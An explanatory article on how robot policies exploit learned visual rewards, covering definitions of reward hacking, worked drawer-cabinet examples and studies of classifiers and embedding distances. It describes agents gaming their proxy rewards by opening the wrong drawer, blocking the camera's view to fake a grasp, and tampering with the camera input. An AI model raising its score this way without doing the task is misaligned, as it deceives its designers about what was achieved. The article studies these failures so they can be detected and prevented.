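# How Robot Policies Exploit Learned Visual Reward Functions

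## Training a robot on a reward computed from camera images

A learned visual reward is a score that a trained neural network computes from a robot's camera images. It replaces a hand-written measure of success when the robot learns a task by trial and error. The network only approximates what the designer wants, so a robot can sometimes raise the score without doing the task. Researchers call this exploitation, or reward hacking. It also occurs in language models that learn from human feedback, and much of the mathematics comes from research on those models.

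Suppose a robot arm in front of a cabinet with three drawers is instructed to open the middle one. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sets up a task like this in simulation and on a physical arm. Although it is one of the simplest manipulation tasks, it is enough to show every part of the problem.

### Reinforcement learning, and why the reward is hard to write

The robot's *policy* is the learned rule that turns an observation (a camera image, the angles of the joints) into the next action, usually a small movement of the gripper. One attempt from start to finish is a *rollout*. At each step $t$ the robot receives a number $r_t$, the *reward*, and the *return* adds these numbers up over the rollout, with later ones counting for less:

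$$R = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_t, \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1.$$

Suppose a rollout ends when the middle drawer opens, and the reward is 1 at that step and 0 before it. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a robot that opens the drawer at step 50 receives a return of about 0.61. One that takes 100 steps receives about 0.37, and one that never opens it receives 0. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to increase the expected return. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) describes the designer's task as specifying a reward for which the policy with the highest expected return also achieves the real objective.

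A simulator can easily check whether a drawer is open because it already stores the drawer's position. In *CriticHack*, the task succeeds when the middle drawer is out by at least 54 mm. With a real cabinet, the robot has to work from camera images, and somebody would have to write a program that finds the middle drawer in them and measures the gap, in any light and with the arm in the way. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) lists what laboratories used instead: thermal cameras to track liquids, motion capture to track objects, and an accelerometer to register the state of a door. Each new task calls for new equipment, and the robot cannot learn anywhere that lacks it. Rewards written as code over object positions have a similar problem. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) finds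 them practical in simulation, but outside it the variables they need are often noisy or missing. Success can also be hard to define, a difficulty that *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (Du, Konyushkova and colleagues, 2023) raises alongside the perceptual one. For example, it is unclear whether a drawer counts as open if it slid out and then halfway back.

One training run in *CriticHack* takes 5,040 rollouts, which makes it impractical for a person to judge each one. Researchers therefore usually collect a limited number of human judgments, train a network to reproduce them, and use the network to score everything else. However, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, surveyed roughly 150 methods for judging robot behavior and found that the easier to obtain, earlier and more frequent a verdict is, the weaker a high score is as evidence that the robot did the task.

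### Four kinds of learned visual reward

The simplest is a *success classifier*, a network that outputs the probability that an image shows the finished task. Somebody collects pictures of the cabinet with the middle drawer open, and pictures of it in other states, and the network learns to tell them apart. Singh and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability as the reward:

$$r(s) = \log p(y = 1 \mid s),$$

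where $s$ is the image and $y = 1$ means success. A probability of 0.01 gives a reward of −4.6 and a probability of 0.9 gives −0.1, so the robot gets some credit for coming close. Other systems pay a flat 1 or 0. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (a separate group from that of *CriticHack*), typically trained one classifier per task on 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure, which took about five minutes of steering the robot by hand. *HACTS* (2025) followed much the same recipe for closing a trash bin, with one camera in front of the robot and one on its wrist.

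An *embedding distance* needs no labelled failures at all. An encoder $\phi$ turns each image into a vector, its embedding, and the designer supplies a picture $g$ of the goal, here the cabinet with its middle drawer out. Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *VIP*, reward each step by how much closer it brings the embedding of the current image $o_t$ to that of the goal:

$$r_t = \lVert \phi(o_t) - \phi(g) \rVert_2 - \lVert \phi(o_{t+1}) - \phi(g) \rVert_2 .$$

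A movement that cuts the distance from 5.0 to 4.6 earns a reward of 0.4, and undoing it earns −0.4. Without discounting, the intermediate distances cancel when the rewards are summed, so the return depends only on where the rollout started and how close its final image is to the goal. The VIP encoder was trained on a large collection of first-person videos of people, with an objective that makes distance track the number of steps left to the goal. *LIV* (2023) extends the idea to goals described in words by placing sentences and images in the same space. According to *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026), most methods for learning a reward from visual input use an encoder and a distance to a goal.

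People often find it easier to say which of two clips is better than to give either one a number. A *reward trained on human preferences* starts from such comparisons, and the link between the comparisons and a numerical reward is the Bradley–Terry model. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, every item has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$, and a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ with probability $p_i / (p_i + p_j)$. Writing $p_i = e^{r_i}$ turns strengths into scores that can take any value. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied the model to clips of robot behavior one or two seconds long. The score of a clip $\sigma$ is the sum of its predicted rewards $\hat r$ over observations $o_t$ and actions $a_t$:

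$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)} .$$

Suppose the rewards total 3 for a clip in which the arm pulls the middle handle and 1 for a clip in which it hovers in front of the cabinet. The model then predicts that a person picks the first clip 88% of the time. Training adjusts $\hat r$ until such predictions fit the choices people made. Totals of 103 and 101 would give the same 88%, because only the difference matters. The comparisons therefore don't determine the zero point, so Christiano and colleagues shift the rewards to an average of zero before using them.

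A classifier for the middle drawer is no help with the bottom one. *General-purpose vision-language reward models* get around this by taking the instruction as an input together with the video. They start as networks pretrained on images and text, and further training on robot data turns them into judges of robot behavior. Du and colleagues pose the matter as a question with a yes-or-no answer, of the form "Did the robot successfully open the middle drawer?" RoboReward, the model of Lee and colleagues, gives a whole episode a score from 1 to 5. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, score every frame. Their network divides progress from 0 to 1 into ten bins and outputs a probability $\hat p_{t,i}$ for each bin, given the frames so far, $o_{1:t}$, and the instruction $l$. The reward is the average of the bin centers $z_i$, weighted by those probabilities:

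$$\hat p_t = \sum_{i=1}^{10} z_i \, \hat p_{t,i}(o_{1:t}, l).$$

A second output gives the probability that the task is complete. Robometer also trains on comparisons between pairs of videos, so it is partly a preference-trained reward.

These models need examples of failure, but robot datasets consist mostly of successes. Lee and colleagues create some of the missing failures by pairing a video with a different instruction. For example, a recording of the middle drawer opening would become a failed attempt to open the top one. Liang and colleagues do something similar, setting the progress target to zero when the video and instruction do not match. In principle, then, both models have been trained to make the distinction the cabinet requires.

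### Ways of optimizing a policy against the reward

*Policy-gradient* methods run the current policy, score its rollouts, and adjust the policy's parameters to make the actions in high-scoring rollouts more likely. They then discard those rollouts and collect new ones. *CriticHack* uses PPO, a common policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. It trains a diffusion policy, a network that produces a short sequence of movements by gradually removing noise from a random start. PPO adjusts all 251.7 million of the policy's parameters over 40 rounds of 126 rollouts.

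*Off-policy* learning reduces wear on a physical robot by reusing old experience. The robot stores every step it takes in a buffer, and a second network, $Q(s, a)$, learns to estimate the return that follows from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. Its training target is the current reward plus the discounted estimate for the next step, $r + \gamma Q(s', a')$. The policy then shifts toward actions with high $Q$. With this approach, Singh and colleagues needed only one to four hours of practice on a real robot. However, because each estimate builds on the next one, a single image that receives too high a reward also raises the estimated value of the actions that lead up to it.

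*Planning by sampling* needs no reinforcement learning beforehand. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, study one such planner, model predictive path integral control (MPPI). They start from a policy that imitates demonstrations. At every control step, the planner draws 256 random variations on that policy's plan, each 20 actions long, and simulates where they lead. It adds up the learned reward over each plan $i$ to get a score $\hat J_i$ and gives the plan a weight proportional to $e^{\hat J_i / \lambda}$. The robot then executes the first action of the weighted average. A lower temperature $\lambda$ makes the planner favor high-scoring plans more strongly. If two plans score 1 and 2, the higher-scoring plan gets 73% of the weight at $\lambda = 1$ and nearly all of it at $\lambda = 0.1$.

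As $\lambda$ goes to zero, the planner executes the top-scoring plan, which is *best-of-N*. Robot builders also apply best-of-N to a finished policy. They sample N candidate actions, score each one, and execute the one with the highest score. This can change the robot's behavior a great deal without changing the policy's parameters. Suppose the policy reaches for the wrong drawer in one sample out of 20, and the reward scores that reach above all other actions. With N = 16, the candidates include at least one such reach 56% of the time, so the robot reaches for the wrong drawer 56% of the time.

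With any of these methods, the reward network can be frozen or can keep learning. Ma and colleagues freeze their encoder and treat it as part of the environment, and *CriticHack* optimizes against frozen rewards throughout. In Christiano and colleagues' method, the policy practices while people compare clips of its recent behavior and the reward network is refit to all comparisons so far. Singh and colleagues have the robot show a person 25 to 75 images during a run, each time choosing the unlabelled image that the classifier rates most likely to be a success. The person's labels are then added to the classifier's training data.

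### Measuring the reward and the policy

A *false positive* is a failure that the reward scores as a success, such as a picture of the closed middle drawer that the classifier labels "open". *Held-out accuracy* is the share of correct judgments on labelled examples kept out of training. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 19 of 20 held-out images of success and 97 of 100 held-out images of failure. Its accuracy is 116 out of 120, or 97%, with three false positives. A classifier that labelled every image a failure would reach 83%. Du and colleagues therefore report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures, which would be 50% for that second classifier. For a reward trained on preferences, the equivalent of held-out accuracy is the share of held-out pairs that it ranks as the person did.

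AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so it doesn't require a cutoff score between the two. Suppose two successful rollouts score 0.9 and 0.6, and three failures score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, where the 0.7 belongs to a rollout that opened the top drawer. The success scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

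*KL divergence* describes the policy rather than the reward. It measures how far the optimized behavior $p$ has moved from the behavior $q$ of a *reference policy*, normally the policy before optimization:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)} .$$

If the reference policy opens the middle drawer in 20% of rollouts, the top drawer in 10% and no drawer in 70%, and optimization changes these rates to 50%, 30% and 20%, the divergence is about 0.54. It is zero when nothing has changed. For a planner that starts with equal weight on 256 plans and ends with all its weight on one, it is $\log 256$, or about 5.5. The divergence doesn't measure whether a change was an improvement. A policy that had moved just as far toward the top drawer could have the same divergence.

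### Is an accurate reward safe to optimize?

The natural precaution is to test the reward first and optimize only if it passes, and some evidence supports this. On three simulated tasks, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's held-out accuracy and the performance of the policy that learned from it. In 2024 work by Luo and colleagues, the classifiers for each task were generally more than 95% accurate on evaluation data. Robots that learned from these classifiers and from human corrections reached near-perfect success on tasks such as seating a memory card in a motherboard.

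But a held-out test draws its failures from whatever somebody happened to record, while an optimizer searches for high scores, such as the three false positives among those 100 failures. In the experiments of Bakshi and Bose, a reward learned from human labels could match people's judgments on most comparisons and still leave a drawer shut in all 20 planning runs. In *CriticHack*, policies opened the wrong drawer more often even as their success rate at opening the right one rose. Another approach, *representation alignment*, tunes the encoder on human judgments until images that a person finds alike for the task are encoded close together. This is meant to make the encoding reflect the position of the middle drawer and not the color of the cabinet. Is a reward safe to optimize if it looks accurate, or if its encoder captures the right features?

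## What counts as exploiting a learned visual reward

A robot exploits a learned visual reward when optimization raises the score through behavior that does not increase the true reward. The true reward is what the designer wants achieved, and experimenters measure it from simulator state or by having a person watch. Two formal definitions are meant to make this idea exact, but they classify some ordinary robots differently, such as one that gets better at opening the middle drawer and also opens the top one more often.

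### Two formal definitions

Researchers call a reward that stands in for the true one a *proxy*. Let $J_R(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under the true reward $R$, and $J_{\tilde R}(\pi)$ its expected return under the proxy $\tilde R$. In 2022 Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, called the two rewards *hackable* if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

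$$J_{\tilde R}(\pi) < J_{\tilde R}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_R(\pi) > J_R(\pi').$$

Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. For example, the true reward might be 1 for opening the middle drawer and 0 for anything else, while the learned network gives 1 for any open drawer. Ignoring discounting, a policy that opens the middle drawer in 50% of rollouts and the top drawer in another 30% has a proxy return of 0.8 and a true return of 0.5. A policy that opens the middle drawer in 30% and the top drawer in another 60% has a proxy return of 0.9 and a true return of 0.3, so the rewards are hackable.

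Lowering the score for the top drawer to 0.5 would make the network rank the two drawers correctly, but it wouldn't fix this. A policy that opens the middle drawer in 40% of rollouts and never opens the top one has a proxy return of 0.4. A policy that opens the middle drawer in only 30% of rollouts and the top one in 40% has a higher proxy return of 0.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove that almost every proxy has this problem. A policy's expected return is a weighted sum,

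$$J_R(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} F^\pi(s,a)\, R(s,a),$$

where $F^\pi(s,a)$ counts how often the policy takes action $a$ in situation $s$, with later visits counting for less. A policy that can adjust its action probabilities freely can shift these counts slightly in many directions. Unless the two rewards rank all policies identically, or one of them is the same for every policy, some small shift raises one sum and lowers the other. This remains true among policies that are already close to optimal for the proxy.

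A proxy reward can be unhackable only when the choice of policies is restricted. In one example, a robot either cleans or skips each of three rooms, and its owner cares about all three equally. A reward for cleaning just the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but a reward for cleaning just the attic is hackable, because the robot then earns more reward for cleaning only the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms.

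By this standard, almost every learned visual reward is hackable, including those that robots learn well from. Skalse and colleagues call the definition arguably too strict and note that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking. The definition also does not account for where training starts or which policies it is likely to reach.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build the starting point in. They compare everything with a base policy $\pi_0$, which here is the reference policy. The proxy must first correlate with the true reward over the situations and actions that $\pi_0$ produces:

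$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[\frac{\tilde R - J_{\tilde R}(\pi_0)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} \cdot \frac{R - J_R(\pi_0)}{\sigma_R}\right] = r > 0 .$$

The returns in this formula are averages per step, and each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation under $\pi_0$. The condition excludes rewards that were unrelated to the task from the start. Reward hacking then occurs when the optimized policy does worse than the reference policy, $J_R(\pi) < J_R(\pi_0)$, so a mediocre policy that still matches or beats the reference doesn't count.

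Suppose the reference policy opens the middle drawer in 20% of rollouts, the top one in 10% and none in 70%, and the network again gives 1 for any open drawer. Treating each rollout as a single step, the correlation between the proxy and true rewards is 0.76. If optimization changes the rates to 50%, 30% and 20%, the true return rises from 0.2 to 0.5, so no hacking has occurred. The proxy is still hackable in this second sense, because a policy that always opens the top drawer gets the highest possible score but a true return of zero. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) accordingly describes the definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues.

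Laidlaw and colleagues tested their definition in five environments, and in all of them unrestrained optimization of a correlated proxy lowered the true reward below the base policy's. In one, a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered. The median true reward was 5.86 for the base policy, 2.35 after optimizing the proxy, and 8.54 after training on the true reward.

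The definition works less well for a robot that starts out unable to do the task. If the reference policy never opens the middle drawer, its true return is zero and cannot fall. The true reward is also constant over its rollouts, so $\sigma_R = 0$ and the correlation is undefined. The definition therefore doesn't apply, however high the robot drives its score by opening the top drawer instead.

A different threshold doesn't solve this. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) propose comparing a policy with what would have happened had nobody deployed it. That threshold separates benefit from harm, so it would miss a robot that exploits its reward without harming anyone.

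Breaking down a gain in score by source helps identify exploitation. In the drawer example, the proxy return rose by 0.5, with 0.3 from the middle drawer and 0.2 from the top drawer. The 0.2 is exploitation, even though the policy as a whole improved. To attribute it to the learned reward, an experimenter needs a second training run that uses the true reward and has the same starting policy, optimizer and budget. If the top drawer also opens more often in that run, the learned reward may not be the cause.

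### Problems that resemble exploitation

A robot can also fail because its reward is too flat or too noisy to learn from. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) distinguish this failure from reward hacking by plotting the progress a reward model estimates against the progress the robot makes. They call a failure reward hacking when estimated progress is high and true progress is low, and *signal-limited* when both are low. When GPT-5 and Gemini served as rewards, most failures were reward hacking, while failures with the team's own model were more often signal-limited.

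A simplified model of policy-gradient training shows why a flat reward has no effect. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, developed it for language models. The policy assigns each behavior $y$ a number $h_y$ and chooses it with probability $\pi(y)$ proportional to $e^{h_y}$. In the simplest case, where behaviors share no features, training changes these numbers at the rate

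$$\frac{d h_y}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\bigl(\tilde R(y) - J_{\tilde R}(\pi)\bigr).$$

If every behavior scores 0.1, the bracket is zero and the policy stays as it is.

Progress can also stall under an accurate reward. Suppose a robot grasps the handle without pulling in 50% of rollouts, for a reward of 0.5, and opens the drawer in 1%, for a reward of 1. The average reward is 0.26, so $h$ grows at a rate of 0.12 for grasping and 0.0074 for opening, about 16 times more slowly. Shang and colleagues prove that such a stall can last arbitrarily long, and that scoring the mediocre behavior too low can speed up learning. This robot learns slowly, but it isn't exploiting the reward if the designer considers a grasped handle half the job.

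An encoder can be sensitive to the wrong things before any optimization begins. For example, its embedding may change as much when a cup on the cabinet moves as when the drawer opens, which an experimenter can discover from still images. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) would count this flaw as hacking if it made the score far too high, because its definition requires only some situation and action whose proxy reward greatly exceeds the true reward. Under that definition, every gross false positive is hacking, even for an image the robot never produces. It is more useful to distinguish the flaw from its exploitation. An encoder that reacts to daylight makes the reward noisy, but the robot can't exploit this because it can't control daylight. It can move the cup, so it may learn to push the cup if doing so raises the reward.

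In *goal misgeneralization*, the reward is correct during training, but the policy learns a goal other than the intended one. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game whose only reward is a coin worth 10 points. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it, the agent still ran competently to the end and generally ignored the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) adds the condition that the model must be able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting, which excludes failures caused by incompetence.

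Rescoring the failed rollouts with the training reward distinguishes goal misgeneralization from exploitation. A robot that exploits its reward gets high reward on its failures, whereas the CoinRun agent gets none for running past the coin. The remedies also differ, since placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behavior, but more varied cabinets would not help a robot that is rewarded for opening the wrong drawer in all of them. The reward network can misgeneralize too, for example if the middle drawer had a red handle in every picture it was trained on. A policy that then learns to open whichever drawer has a red handle is exploiting that error.

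*Tampering* interferes with the process that produces the reward. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues distinguish changing the reward function, or the feedback that trains it, from corrupting its input. Putting a picture in front of the camera corrupts the input. So does closing the cameras, as a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess does in a standard example repeated in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026). Skalse and colleagues treat all tampering as a special case of reward hacking and consider its boundary imprecise, because a reward could in principle penalize any tampering whose effects it can detect.

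The distinction between exploiting the network and faking the camera's view still matters for choosing a remedy. In ordinary exploitation, the camera shows the scene accurately but the network scores it too highly, so a better network would help. If the robot holds a photograph of an open drawer in front of the lens, even a perfect network could not determine from the image whether the real drawer is open.

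### Unfamiliar images and familiar failures

Ordinary exploitation can arise in two ways. Sometimes optimization leads the policy to images unlike the network's training data, and the network overrates some of them. Laidlaw and colleagues describe their cases this way. In their traffic simulator, the proxy is average speed, which correlates with short commutes when people drive normally. The optimized cars block the on-ramps, which human drivers rarely do, so highway traffic flows freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely. Christiano and colleagues saw something similar in the game Pong when they trained the reward only on comparisons from the start of training. The policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so volleys went on endlessly.

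In other cases, the robot already makes the mistake before optimization and the reward model already overrates it, so the policy learns to make it more often. In the *CriticHack* experiments, Luo and colleagues found that the reward model scored the initial policy's wrong-drawer rollouts far above average, so the training that followed did not have to discover a new kind of image.

The factor $\pi(y)$ in the equation of Shang and colleagues suggests that a failure that already occurs in one rollout out of ten can grow from the first update, while an overrated behavior that the policy almost never produces barely grows. They prove that if two rewards differ only on sufficiently rare behaviors, the policies that learn from them stay close together. But the permitted starting probability of those behaviors shrinks exponentially as training gets longer, so the guarantee is weak for a long run.

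People can find familiar failures in advance by watching the initial policy and checking the scores its failures receive. They can't learn this way how the network will score images that no policy has yet produced. A positive correlation under the reference policy doesn't rule out either problem. In the drawer example, the correlation was 0.76 even with the familiar failure included.

### Hard cases

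OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the method of Christiano and colleagues, describes the best-known case of a robot exploiting a visual judgment. The robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it put its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Skalse and colleagues describe this as tricking the reward model, but in OpenAI's account the mistake began with the human evaluators. The reward model had learned from their choices and may have predicted them perfectly.

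This is exploitation because the designers wanted the object in the gripper. It would not be if the true reward were the evaluators' approval. The error was in the labels, so testing the network against the same evaluators could not have exposed it, and more comparisons from the same view could have reinforced it. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth. The case is closer to ordinary exploitation than to a photograph held in front of the lens, because the camera still showed the gripper where it was. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition handles the case badly because the method starts from random behavior, and if that behavior never grasps the object, there is no true success to lose.

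A policy is harder to classify when its successes and failures both increase. In *CriticHack*, success at opening the middle drawer rose by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures rose by 10.9, while training on the simulator's own signal raised only success. If only success counts, the true return went up, so the policy is not hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. But the user might also subtract a penalty $c$ whenever the robot opens the wrong drawer, even if it also opens the middle one. The total share of rollouts that open the wrong drawer rose by 15.7 points, so the true return would change by $0.102 - 0.157c$, which is negative once $c$ exceeds about 0.65. The classification therefore depends on the size of the penalty. Classifying the policy by where its score came from avoids this dependence, because opening the wrong drawer is never worth more than leaving it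 closed, whatever the penalty.

A robot may also complete the task in a way the user dislikes. In a mild example from OpenAI's post, a simulated robot trained with a hand-written reward learned to do a backflip, but much less elegantly than one trained from human comparisons. Skalse and colleagues' theorem implies that if the true reward includes everything a person values, a reward for one narrow task will always be hackable.

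Whether a robot is exploiting its reward depends on how the network scores the alternatives. If slamming a drawer open scores the same as pulling it gently, optimization favors neither. If slamming scores higher, perhaps because the drawer ends up further out, the robot is exploiting the reward, provided that the designer wanted gentleness. Measurements from simulator state usually leave out such preferences. For instance, the success rate in *CriticHack* includes rollouts that open the top drawer along with the middle one, and these became more common by 4.8 percentage points. The designer should decide before training starts whether they count as successes.

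## How success classifiers and embedding distances give high scores to failures

Success classifiers and embedding distances give high scores to failures for different reasons. A classifier's output is unpredictable for images unlike its training images. An embedding distance rewards every image the encoder places near the goal, even if the task is not done. Most of the documented cases date from 2019 to 2024, and the networks were small by current standards, so the cases are better evidence of how exploitation works than of how often it happens today.

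### Classifiers outside their training images

Suppose a classifier for the middle drawer uses a single feature $x$, the size of the dark area at the drawer's front. An open drawer exposes its dark interior, so let $x$ be 0 in every training image of a closed drawer and 1 in every training image of an open one. Training settles on a weight of 6 and a bias of −3:

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(6x - 3)}} .$$

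The closed drawer then scores 0.047 and the open one 0.953. If the robot holds its black gripper in front of the closed drawer, the dark area becomes three times as large as in any picture of success. The classifier outputs 0.9999997 at $x = 3$, so this failure scores higher than every real success.

Nothing in training discourages this, because the training loss only adds up errors on the training images. A second classifier shows how much freedom that leaves:

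$$p'(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(6x - 3 - 3x(x-1))}} .$$

The extra term is zero at $x = 0$ and at $x = 1$, so the two classifiers agree on every training image and have the same loss. But at $x = 3$, the second outputs 0.047. A neural network is flexible enough to learn either classifier.

How much the robot gains from the gripper trick depends on how the designer turns the probability into a reward. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability, the robot gets −3.05 per step when the drawer is closed, −0.05 when it is open, and almost exactly 0 for the gripper trick. The reward for the trick is barely higher than for the real task, but the trick is much easier, so the robot will probably find it first and then have almost nothing to gain by opening the drawer. Some methods use the log-odds, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, which have no upper limit. The robot then gets 3 per step when the drawer is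 open and 15 for the trick.

In 2019 Singh and colleagues described this weakness in what they called naive classifiers, which learn once from a fixed set of successes and failures. They argued that how much a policy exploits such a classifier depends strongly on which failures are in the set, and that only failures covering the whole range of possible states would rule out exploitation. Nobody could collect such a set for their physical experiments, where each image had 21,168 numbers (84 by 84 pixels in three colors). Partial coverage was still enough in the 2024 work of Luo and colleagues, though a person also corrected the robots as they practiced.

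Singh and colleagues tested a naive classifier on a physical robot arm with three tasks: pushing a mug onto a coaster, draping a cloth over a box, and sliding a book into a gap on a shelf. The resulting policies failed all 10 trials of each task. Their full method, which retrains the classifier while the robot learns, succeeded in every trial.

The authors attribute the naive classifier's problems to exploitation, but these results can't separate exploitation from a lack of guidance, because they show only success rates and not the scores that the classifier gave to failed attempts. The team's simulations suggest that a lack of guidance was at least part of the problem. When they rewarded the robot with the simulator's own success signal, it did about as badly at opening a cabinet door as with the naive classifier, failing in nearly all of the five runs with each. The simulator's signal was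 accurate, so the robot probably failed because it hardly ever received a reward to learn from. A classifier whose score jumps abruptly from near 0 to near 1 creates the same difficulty.

To make the score rise more gradually, the team used *mixup*, which blends pairs of training images and their labels. A blend of 70% open drawer and 30% closed drawer gets the label 0.7. Mixup greatly helped with opening the door and picking up a ball, but slightly hurt performance at pushing a mug. It only adds examples between existing ones, and the gripper at $x = 3$ lies beyond them, so mixup can improve a flat signal without removing the false positive.

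### Different scenes with similar embeddings

An embedding distance is computed from the image's embedding, so two scenes with the same embedding earn the same reward. The VIP encoder of Ma and colleagues reduces an image of 150,528 numbers to a vector of 1,024, so it must discard much of the detail. Discarding the color of the cabinet helps, but discarding the gap above the drawer can make a failure score as high as a success.

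The theory behind VIP doesn't rule out such mistakes. Ma and colleagues prove that the distance to the goal shrinks at every step along an optimal path if each action has a predictable result and the distance correctly measures how far the robot is from reaching the goal. But a robot can also shrink the distance without being on a path to success. The encoder also learned from videos of people pursuing goals, which contain few examples of scenes that look finished but aren't.

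Suppose an embedding has just two coordinates, one for the arm's pose and one for the drawer. The goal picture is at (0, 0) and the starting image is at (4.9, 1), a distance of 5. If the robot copies the arm's pose from the goal picture and leaves the drawer shut, it reaches (0, 1), at a distance of 1. It has gained 4 of the 5 available points without touching the drawer. To gain the last point, it has to move its arm back to the handle, perhaps to (2, 1), where the distance is 2.24. This lowers its score by 1.24 points before the drawer moves, so a policy that has learned to hold the pose may never leave it.

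Biza, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *On-Robot Reinforcement Learning with Goal-Contrastive Rewards*, describe a VIP reward for a robot that was supposed to pick up a cube. The reward was also high when the arm matched its pose in the goal picture but the cube was still on the table. They note that robots tend to discover such failures because these are easier to reach than the real goal. The paper gives this case as an example and does not measure how often the problem occurs.

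Biza and colleagues suspect the same weakness in LIV and R3M, another encoder trained on videos of people. The argument would also apply to RoboCLIP, a 2023 method that compares a video of the whole attempt with a demonstration or a written description. For LIV and RoboCLIP, though, this is an inference from how the rewards work, not a measurement.

Ma and colleagues had measured exploitation more systematically in 2022. They used a sampling planner on 12 tasks in a simulated kitchen, each seen from three cameras. They ran every candidate plan in the simulator, so errors in predicting the arm's motion could not explain the failures. As they increased the number of candidates per step from the default of 32, average success with VIP rose to 44%. Success often fell with R3M and with ResNet, a standard image-recognition network. The team called this reward hacking. A larger search is better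 at finding high-scoring plans, so a fall in success is good evidence of exploitation.

A low success rate with a fixed number of candidates is weaker evidence that a reward favors failures. CLIP, a network that places images and captions in a shared space, also did worse than VIP in the kitchen, but the team did not repeat the larger searches with it. Its reward may have been misleading, or just too uneven to follow. Ma and colleagues found that the distance to the goal sometimes rises for a few frames even in successful demonstrations, though less often with VIP than with the other encoders. Such a rise can stall a planner even if the reward doesn't score failures highly.

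The results for VIP do not contradict the cube example. More than half of the kitchen runs still failed, and an average can rise even while policies exploit the reward on some tasks. Only 8 of the 12 tasks had a camera view from which VIP's reward correlated highly with a hand-written one.

An imperfect reward of this kind can still work better than an accurate one. When the team switched from planning to reinforcement learning, the VIP reward led to success in 40% of cases, while the robot solved none of the tasks with a reward given only for real success.

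Other embedding rewards fail because their scores vary too little to guide the agent. A 2025 student project for a Stanford reinforcement learning course used CLIP to guide an agent to a green square in a small grid world. The reward measured how well the picture matched a written description of the goal. CLIP correctly gave the goal its highest score, but the scores of all other positions lay between about 0.53 and 0.58. The agent had no high-scoring failure to exploit, but it moved around at random and never learned the task.

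Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PROGRESSOR*, found a similar weakness in VIP and R3M on a physical robot. For each of four tasks, they recorded 20 successful demonstrations and 20 failures, such as reaching for a drawer and missing the handle by a few centimeters. On the drawer task, VIP and R3M separated failures from successes less clearly than the team's own reward did. The robot then learned by imitating the recordings, with each action weighted by $e^{0.1 r}$, where $r$ is the action's learned reward. If a good action scores 0.5 higher than a bad one, it gets about 5% more weight, and if they score the same, the robot imitates both equally. Because the robot learned only from recordings, it could not search for new images that the encoder overrates, so the poor results with VIP and R3M point to a weak signal rather than exploitation.

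### Failures hidden along the camera's line of sight

With only one camera, two different scenes can look alike before any encoder processes them. In a simple camera model, a point at sideways position $X$, height $Y$ and depth $Z$ appears in the image at

$$(u, v) = \left( \frac{fX}{Z}, \frac{fY}{Z} \right),$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. Put the target at $(0.2, 0.1, 1.0)$ meters and the gripper half way along the line of sight, at $(0.1, 0.05, 0.5)$. Both appear at $(0.2f, 0.1f)$. The gripper overlaps the target in the image even though it is 0.51 meters away.

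If a camera with a focal length of 500 pixels is one meter from the target, a gripper 5 cm to the side of the target appears 25 pixels off in the image. A gripper half a meter in front of the target, along the camera's line of sight, doesn't appear off at all. It does look twice as large as a gripper at the target, and its shadow falls elsewhere, so a network could use these cues to estimate depth. If the network relies instead on how much the gripper and target overlap in the image, it gives a high reward to a gripper anywhere along the line of sight, although only one point on that line is the target.

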